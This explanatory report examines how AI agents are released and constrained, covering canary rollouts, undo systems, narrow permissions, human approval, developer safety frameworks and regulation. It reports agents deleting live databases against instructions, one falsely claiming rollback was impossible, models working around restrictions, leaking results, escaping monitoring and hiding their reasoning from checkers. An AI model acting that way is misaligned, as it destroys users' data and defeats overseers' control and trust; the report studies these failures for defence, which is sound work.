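The problem with the metrics also applies to agents, although GPT-4o was a chat model and could affect the world only through people who read its replies. A shop's refund agent that pays everybody who complains will have happier customers, shorter conversations and fewer cases passed to staff than the version it replaces. To detect the fault, the shop needs a measure that gets worse when the agent overpays, such as the share of a random sample of refunds that staff judge to be wrong.

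Technical metrics can miss faults too. *Agent Mesh* (2026) analyses 147 incidents on a platform whose agents write and repair software, and concludes that error rates and elapsed time are the wrong signals to watch. In one incident, an agent made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes and stopped only when a person ended the run. A count of identical calls would have exposed the repetition within a minute or two.

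### One harmful action in 10,000 tasks

Suppose a large company's agent handles a million tasks a day and takes one harmful action per 10,000 tasks. A 1% canary lasting an hour covers

1,000,000 × 0.01 / 24 ≈ 417 tasks.

If an agent takes a harmful action in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, the chance that a canary release of 417 tasks includes no harmful action is 0.9999⁴¹⁷, or about 96%. The canary will very likely pass, and after full release, at a million tasks a day, the agent will take about 100 harmful actions a day.

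| Canary | Tasks covered | Chance of no harmful action | Expected harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for an hour | 417 | 96% | 0.04 |
| 5% for six hours | 12,500 | 29% | 1.25 |
| 1% for three days | 30,000 | 5% | 3 |
| 10% for a day | 100,000 | Under 0.01% | 10 |

The second row matches the first stage of a rollout at Vercel, a web-hosting company. According to paddo, the rollout moves through 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. A bigger or longer canary is more likely to reveal the problem, but only because it exposes real people to more harmful actions. That may be acceptable when the harm is a wrong £30 refund, but it is much harder to justify when the harm is a leaked address.

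A single harmful action is also weak evidence about whether the new version is worse than the old one. If the rate of harmful actions rises from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 2 in 10,000, the company needs about 235,000 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1% of traffic, the new version would take more than three weeks to handle that many. The refund shop gets 1,000 complaints a day, so a one-hour 1% canary would handle fewer than one on average.

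All of these figures hold only if somebody recognises the harm at once. A payment system records a refund to the wrong person as a successful payment, so the shop may learn of it only when the right customer complains or an accountant checks the month's transactions. As paddo points out, showing a change to 5% of users for six hours doesn't reveal a problem that surfaces only in complaints three weeks later.

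Some faults also appear only in sessions with a particular history. The bug that kept clearing Claude Code's reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a one-hour canary limited to new sessions would have ended before the bug could appear.

### Customers who share a database

A canary's control group is a fair comparison only if the new version doesn't affect it. Suppose the new refund agent stops asking for photographs, and customers mention this online. People in the control group may then start making false claims too, which hides part of the difference between the versions. The two versions might also share a daily limit on refunds. If the new one uses it up by noon, the old one's refunds start to fail and the new version looks better. If the new version damages the shared order records, both groups are harmed equally and the comparison shows no difference.

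The shop can reduce the effect of gossip by releasing the new version to a whole region instead of a random 1% of customers, but this doesn't separate the databases.

Agents can also interfere with each other's work. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) describes a case in which one agent reads a record and makes a plan, a second agent changes the record, and the first then carries out its outdated plan. Locking the record during each tool call doesn't prevent this, because the change happens between calls. A small canary is especially bad at revealing such collisions. If they happen between pairs of conversations that the new version handles, a 1% canary produces about one ten-thousandth as many as a full release (0.01 × 0.01).

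### What remains after a rollback

By Sunday 27 April 2025, OpenAI could tell that the GPT-4o update was not working as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the effect and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. It restored the earlier model but could not undo anything people had already done on the newer model's advice.

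On the same timetable, the agent with a million tasks a day would take about 350 harmful actions between full release and the end of the rollback. The rollback is well worth having because it prevents a further 100 a day, but it doesn't reverse the refunds and parcel cancellations already made in error.

Even restoring the agent is harder than redeploying a software artifact, because the team has to restore matching versions of the prompt, model and tools. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* warns that teams that never rehearse a rollback may discover missing permissions or mismatched prompt and tool versions during their first real emergency. Memory adds another difficulty, because if the faulty version saved a note that a customer never has to return goods, the old version will read the note and may act on it.

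### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Database researchers faced a similar problem with long jobs that fail partway. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, which divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with a second step that compensates for it. If a booking program reserves a hotel and a car but then can't get a flight, it cancels the car and then the hotel. The hotel may keep a fee, so the outcome is acceptable but differs slightly from never having booked.

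*Revisable by Design* (2026) applies this idea to agents. An action is reversible if an inverse action exactly restores the earlier state. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but some other action leaves an acceptable result. It is irreversible if compensating for it is impossible or prohibitively costly.

| What the refund agent does | Class | What an attempt to undo it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
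| Marks an order "under review" | Reversible | Nothing, if nobody has acted on the mark |
| Cancels a delivery | Compensable | A parcel that arrives late |
| Pays £30 to the wrong customer | Compensable if the customer cooperates | Staff time, an awkward letter and perhaps a £30 loss |
| E-mails one customer's address to another | Irreversible | A stranger who knows the address |

An action's class depends on its circumstances as well as on the tool. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

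- Somebody has a complete record of the earlier state.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

The researchers rated 536 tools that companies offer to agents, 333 of which only read information. They put 115 of the other 203 (57%) in the least recoverable of five classes, which includes any tool meant to deliver content to outsiders. The ratings are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a less recoverable class. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but tools with permanent effects are clearly common.

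Compensation also comes after the harm. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) calls it useful but weaker than prevention for irreversible payments, messages, disclosures and physical actions.

### Undo systems for agents

Several research groups have built undo functions for agents, which work best on files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working files each time the language model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint, write itself a note about what went wrong and continue from there. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 62% when it carried on after mistakes. Rewinding gave both GPT-5.4 and its smaller version a higher success rate than carrying on or restarting. But the system restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It cannot undo network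 requests or calls to outside services, which include everything the refund agent does for a customer.

Restoring files can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased someone else's later work. Merging the versions kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. They found the same problem in a database, where deleting a table the agent had created made the database look as it had before but also destroyed a row that someone had since added.

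Atomix, the system that Mohammadi and colleagues built, avoids some of this by delaying irreversible actions. When an agent tries to send an e-mail, for example, Atomix reports to the agent that the e-mail is queued and sends it only once the rest of the job has succeeded. Atomix carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the job later fails.

In a test on τ-bench's retail tasks, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. A GPT-4.1 agent using Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. With six other methods, including saga-style compensation, it completed between 0% and 7%. Returning to a checkpoint and replaying the steps completed 16 of 30, but this method can't unsend an e-mail. In a separate test of irreversible messages, Atomix blocked all 500 that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

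These results depend on engineers having classified every tool correctly. Atomix also does not check whether an action is a good idea. If the refund agent picks the wrong customer and every later step succeeds, Atomix will release the payment.

An agent may be unable to tell whether there is anything to undo. Suppose the payment company pays a refund but the network drops its confirmation. The agent gets an error, tries again and pays twice. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,880 pairs of trials on two small open models, with the confirmation lost in one trial of each pair. The models completed 84% of the tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered correctly in only 47% of the cases they could normally handle. Simply retrying duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

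The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on each request that lets the server recognise a repeat and ignore it. Using these keys raised correct recovery from 40% to 100% for a subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer. On five tasks whose servers ignored the keys, retrying duplicated the action every time. The two models are weak by current standards, but Sah and colleagues found a similar gap with newer commercial models. Whatever model the shop uses, it can avoid most double refunds by choosing a payment company whose servers support these keys.

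The ability to undo actions can also make an agent better at its job. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) describes STRATUS, an agent that repairs faults in cloud services and returns the system to a safe state if a repair fails. On two benchmarks, it fixed at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents. However, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, reports that rollback is the rarest capability it examined and that the ability to undo outside effects, such as payments, is even rarer.

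### Replit, July 2025

A pipeline controls whether an agent enters service but does not check the agent's later actions. In two well-documented cases, an agent already in service deleted a company's live database.

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. According to SaaStr, the agent received empty results from some database queries and then ran destructive commands on the live database. It deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was not supposed to change anything. Lemkin had repeated that instruction 11 times in capital letters.

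The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback function that covered database changes, and SaaStr recovered its data. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was only a demonstration, although the data was real.

At the time, Replit used one database for previews, tests and live service. Within 72 hours, its chief executive announced that new apps would get separate databases for development and live use, and that the agent would be confined to the development database by default. Replit also promised one-click restoration and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

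### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when its login details failed to match. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, a code that lets a program log in, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete anything in the account. With one command to Railway, which hosted the data, the agent deleted the live database in nine seconds, along with the backups stored with it.

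The next morning, people arrived to pick up cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

Railway later recovered everything from separate disaster backups. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway's chief executive told ABC News this took 30 minutes once he was in touch with Crane. Recovering the data could not undo the disruption to the rental businesses that Saturday.

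Both agents disobeyed written instructions. Cursor's rules prohibited its agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why it acted, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation for anything, but the incident shows that writing such rules does not guarantee that an agent will follow them.

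PocketOS's release pipeline could not have helped, because the agent sent its command straight to Railway without trying to release anything. Rolling back PocketOS's or Cursor's software would not have restored any bookings either. Crane says that Railway's chief executive first responded, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." In Railway's public reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company continuously tests its own built-in agent. But this command came from another company's agent, through an older interface that lacked the usual protections.

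### Narrow permissions

An action-level check is a permission, rule or approval that applies to one proposed action just before the agent would carry it out. The most dependable kind is a permission that doesn't include the harmful action. A token limited to web addresses would have prevented the PocketOS deletion whatever the agent decided, and separate databases would have prevented the Replit deletion.

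Crane and Railway disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the design made the broadest one the easiest to create. In either case a busy developer will probably create a token with more access than the task requires, so a narrower token needs to be the default.

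The shop can also stage a release by permission instead of by traffic. It might let the new agent serve all customers but limit it to £20 per refund and £500 a day in total. The agent can then lose at most £500 a day in refunds, and the shop can raise the limits as evidence accumulates. The daily total matters because an agent can combine permitted actions into a forbidden one, for example by paying a £60 refund in three parts. To prevent leaks, the shop needs a separate restriction, such as giving the agent access only to the order under discussion.

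### Rehearsing an action

If the agent does need a dangerous permission, a dry run can show what an action would do before it happens. PostgresAI, which sells database tools, tests this for database changes in *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026). It let leading models change live test databases under heavy use, and the models caused measurable harm 13 times. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the best score, but in all five attempts at one task it broke an unstated rule against restarting the database.

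PostgresAI then replayed the proposed changes through a system with separate roles. One model proposes a change, a program rehearses it on a copy of the database, a second model reviews the results, and the program applies only what the reviewer approves. The system blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 others. This is promising, but 13 cases is a small sample (the 95% interval for the blocking rate runs from 67% to 99%), and the company tested the system on the same cases it had used to develop it.

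The failures show that testing on a copy can miss harm to the live system. A change that briefly locks a table on a small copy can block a huge live table for much longer, and one reviewing model approved a dangerous lock for this reason. Another model deleted indexes that looked unused on the main server, although a second server depended on them. A third reviewer blocked almost everything. Too much caution can also prevent useful work. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 completed markedly fewer tasks when a reviewer rejected seemingly unsafe actions.

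The refund agent can test a payment on a copy of the order system, which would reveal a refund of £300 on a £30 order but not how the customer will react.

### Delaying the point of no return

Delaying an irreversible action leaves time to cancel it. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its programming interface deleted them immediately. Crane contacted the company within 10 minutes, so the same delay on the interface would almost certainly have saved the data. Railway has since added the delay there so that "an overeager agent can't wipe out data in a single round-trip" (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

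On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had already lost a volume through the same interface. In Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. A delay has to cover every route to the action, because an agent will use whichever route it finds.

Delaying an action helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the action takes effect. A shop whose agent issues refunds and answers customers could hold each refund for six hours while a program looks for odd patterns, such as ten refunds to one bank account. Honest customers would hardly notice the wait. But the agent's replies have to go out within seconds, so a delay cannot stop it from telling one customer another's address.

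### Human approval and its limits

The remaining option is to ask a person before each risky action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't reveal what the action would do. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains. The study covers only cases that ended in damage, so it doesn't measure how often approval prevents damage.

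*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals of an agent's requests can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work rather than greater trust. One interviewee refused several requests and watched the agent continue with another approach, but could not tell whether it still respected the refusal.

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how many prompts different rules would produce. They applied each rule to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. The runs included 1,209 harmless ones and 29 in which planted instructions had led the agent to take an identifiable action for an attacker.

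| When the system asks a person | Attackers' actions that trigger a prompt | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only before high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that changes something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Before actions that are hard to undo or could send out data the agent has read | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule covers all 29 attacks with almost no extra prompts, but it catches the 11 it adds only because it treats visiting a web page as a way to leak data. The person may also approve a harmful action despite the prompt. Each of the last two rules produces about 1.6 prompts per harmless run. At that rate, the shop's 1,000 complaints a day would produce nearly 1,600 prompts. At 30 seconds each, these would take staff 13 hours a day, and staff would soon stop reading them.

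Approval is more likely to work if the shop reserves it for the few actions that no other check can make safe. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation only for actions that nothing can compensate for. The approval prompt should also describe the effect, such as "Pay £450 to an account this customer has never used; the bank cannot recall it", and list related actions from the same conversation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links the action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. If the shop sends 1% of its complaints to staff, they will have ten decisions a day, and time to open the order and read the conversation before each one.

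## Who decides on release, and by what rule?

Action-level checks limit what a released agent can do, but someone or something still has to decide whether each new version goes live. At the shop, a program could decide by comparing test scores with a fixed threshold, or the head of customer service could decide after reading the results. The payment company could also insist on approving any agent that moves money through its system.

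### Thresholds, people and outside authorities

| Deployment gate | Evidence it needs | Who can override it | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic threshold | A number that somebody can measure before the release | Anyone who can edit the threshold or release by hand | Whatever the designers programmed |
| Named person or committee | Anything they consider relevant, including experts' doubts | Their superiors | They use their judgement, often with a deadline approaching |
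| Outside authority | Whatever its rules require the maker to submit | A court or a higher authority, but not the maker | Usually no approval, because the maker has to prove its case |

A threshold applies the same standard to every release, but it can use only what somebody has measured. That excludes doubts like those expert testers had after trying the GPT-4o update. A threshold also needs a rule for unclear results, and AgentAssay's rule is to refer them to a person.

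The person who decides on release can take account of a tester's unease or an odd log entry, but can also explain away a bad result when the launch is due. Settling the burden of proof in advance helps. When there is doubt, the new version goes out if the rule is to release unless somebody objects, but the old one stays in place if somebody must sign off first.

An outside authority has no launch date to meet, but it depends heavily on what the maker submits and could not review every version from a team that releases 20 times a day.

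The shop can use different gates for different changes. It might let the pipeline release a reworded help page, require a manager's signature before the agent gets a new tool, and ask the payment company before raising the refund limit.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

Companies that train the most capable models use both capability thresholds and committees to decide on release. The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines High and Critical levels for dangerous abilities. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees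 those decisions.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. If the risk remaining after safeguards is too high, OpenAI does not release the model until it has added more safeguards. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological, chemical and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI calls its levels for loss of control exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself. The levels most relevant to an agent acting without permission are therefore among the least settled parts of the framework.

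Under the framework, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out.

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, because the model's early test results were so strong. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

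OpenAI released the model later that month. Its *Safety overview* describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, whether a user or the model initiates them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company had also planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

Even the highest danger level did not block the launch. It required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's own leaders decided when those were good enough. Safety requirements can still delay a release, however. The company later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

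Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, reports that accompany a model's release. The card for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), updated in October, includes tests of whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and avoid deceiving users. These tests are more relevant to an agent than tests of what a model knows.

### Anthropic's move away from a fixed rule

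Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, came closer to an automatic gate. According to the research organisation GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under the July version (Anthropic, 2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may then develop or release. Their decision is final unless it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models, in which case the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board, must also approve.

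The policy recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its systems will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. Its reason is that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, however, it promises to delay development and release as needed until it can make the strong argument or loses the lead.

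An inconclusive result therefore no longer stops Anthropic automatically, but the old rule had become difficult to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research was increasingly hard and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Judgements are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and shows the full text to at least 200 employees. It must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also demand a review at any time. Reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot block a release.

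*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a similar pilot at OpenAI, in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

### Models that act before their launch

A release check at public launch protects people only if the product can do little harm before then. A pricing service on a test server meets that condition, but an agent can change the company's files, code and accounts as soon as employees start using it. According to Anthropic's policy, models used heavily inside an AI company could also manipulate how their successors are trained, and even the evidence about their own safety.

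OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI let a limited number of employees use it, and it behaved in ways that the company's tests had not captured. When it met a technical restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models had stopped. In one internal evaluation, it published its results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but together did something nobody would have approved.

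OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The company then replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

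OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, a day before it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which was a much worse failure of internal control. Another unreleased model played a key role in the breach, and OpenAI did not learn of it until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. A gate that applied only to public launches would not have covered either model.

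The company then paused its largest planned training run of this kind and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also expanded its automatic monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they halt the process.

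OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. According to EconoTimes, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. The company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. In September, the monitoring detected a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

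Anthropic's policy handles internal use mainly through reporting. If the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly more risk of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and employees may be using the model throughout that time. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, but the policy does not set a particular test that a model must pass before employees can use it.

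A staff trial of the refund agent can be as dangerous to the shop as a public one if the agent has access to live orders, so the agent should pass the shop's gate before the staff trial starts.

### Doubts among the developers' staff

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people checking them. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told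 Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

One proposal was to stop releasing future frontier models publicly and use them only inside the companies that develop them. This would keep the models away from people who might misuse them, but it would not protect anyone from harm the models caused on their own.

An Anthropic spokesperson made nearly the same point: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It mentioned delaying the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

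The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources and does not estimate how many employees share their doubts. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the central claim, that the companies have had trouble containing unreleased models, matches what both companies published about their own incidents in 2026, and neither company denied it in its response.

### Changes approved in advance

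Regulators of medical devices and cars have dealt with repeated software updates for years. They cannot review every change, so they approve in advance either certain kinds of change or the manufacturer's process for handling changes.

In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they carry. For example, the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner, and to release a new version only if it still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can release any version that meets these conditions without another application. It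 generally needs new approval for a significant change outside the plan, such as using the program to look for tumours.

This is close to an automatic threshold, except that an outside authority agrees to the test before anyone knows the results. The law also limits gradual decline. Makers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is as safe and effective as an existing one. If the existing device has been updated under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally reviewed. A canary compares each version only with the last, so many small declines can each pass unnoticed.

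UN Regulation 156, which came into force in January 2021, covers software updates for vehicles in countries that apply it. In the European Union it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. An authority first inspects the maker's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the maker must then assess whether it could affect anything the authority approved, such as the brakes or steering. If it could, the maker has to go back to the authority; otherwise, the maker can release the update and keep a record. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state.

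The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which include programs that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. After a "substantial modification", the provider must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements.

| Rule | What the maker can change without fresh approval | What requires a new review |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Changes described in the approved plan that pass its tests | Significant changes outside the plan, including a new medical use |
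| UN Regulation 156 | Software that does not affect the vehicle's approval | Updates that could affect an approved system |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Changes planned and documented in the first assessment, and minor ones | Unplanned changes that affect compliance, or a change of purpose |

The provider often carries out the EU assessment itself, so the new review is not always external. Under Regulation 156, the maker also decides first whether an update matters, so the authority may never examine an update that the maker wrongly considers harmless.

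The shop could write its own change control plan. It might allow changes to the prompt and the help pages if the agent passes a test on a fixed set of complaints and keeps the same tools and refund limits. Giving the agent power to cancel deliveries would then need a manager's approval. But the FDA's plans and Regulation 156 are designed for changes the maker decides to make, so they are less helpful when a supplier changes something without the shop's knowledge.

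### The new laws on frontier models

According to GovAI, developers' own frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. All three regulate the release of the most capable models, but none requires developers to get a government's permission first.

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A developer that releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, must publish a report on it, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. Large developers must also explain how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15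 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

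In the EU, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. They can do this by following a voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI does. Under its own framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. It considers whether to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, and also after a serious incident or a material change in a model's abilities. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

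The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway, and the American laws apply to the company that trains its model, not to the shop.

These laws make it easier to hold developers to their own rules, but authorities will mostly act after something has gone wrong. EconoTimes reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped test environments, and asked the court to order safeguards.

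### Gradual release or a safety case first?

Developers and their critics disagree about what should happen before a powerful agent is released. Supporters of gradual release argue that no laboratory test can anticipate everything a model will do, so a company should start with a few users while the stakes are low, watch closely and expand as it learns. OpenAI draws this lesson from its long-running model, because employees' use of it revealed failures that the company was able to fix before more people had access. Developers who withhold a model until they fully understand it could also fail to ever reach that understanding.

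Others argue that a system able to cause severe or irreversible harm should first have a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that its risks are acceptably low. Nuclear and aviation companies already write such cases. On this view, the absence of known problems is not enough, because a single failure in the trial could be the disaster the trial was meant to prevent. A trial without visible problems is also weak evidence of safety if the model can deceive its monitors, and one researcher told Mills that models smarter than people will "be able to trick us successfully."

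The companies' positions are mixed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It said these documents would ideally be full safety cases. This requirement would apply well before anyone used the system, although OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that it is still working towards.

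Much of the dispute depends on facts that people could, at least in principle, check:

- How much harm a small trial can do. Few people would demand a safety case for an agent that can lose at most a few hundred pounds, but the argument for one is much stronger if the agent can reach other companies' computers.
- How quickly the developer would notice. OpenAI's monitors detected its research model's internet access in September 2026, but it had taken the company a week to learn of the Hugging Face breach.
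- How much one model's trial reveals about the next. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, so years of experience with them would not have prepared anybody for one that kept trying.
- Whether anyone can write a sound safety case. Testing alone cannot show that a catastrophic action is rare enough, and OpenAI acknowledges that each new level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation. If no developer can meet the standard, requiring a safety case amounts to a ban.
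- What competitors would do in the meantime. Anthropic fears that a developer that waits alone will lose its influence to less careful ones, but its policy also states that this situation has not yet arisen.

The answers can differ for two abilities of the same agent. If the refund limit is low, the shop can learn about wrong refunds from a live trial. But before the trial starts, it needs good reason to believe that the agent can't leak addresses.
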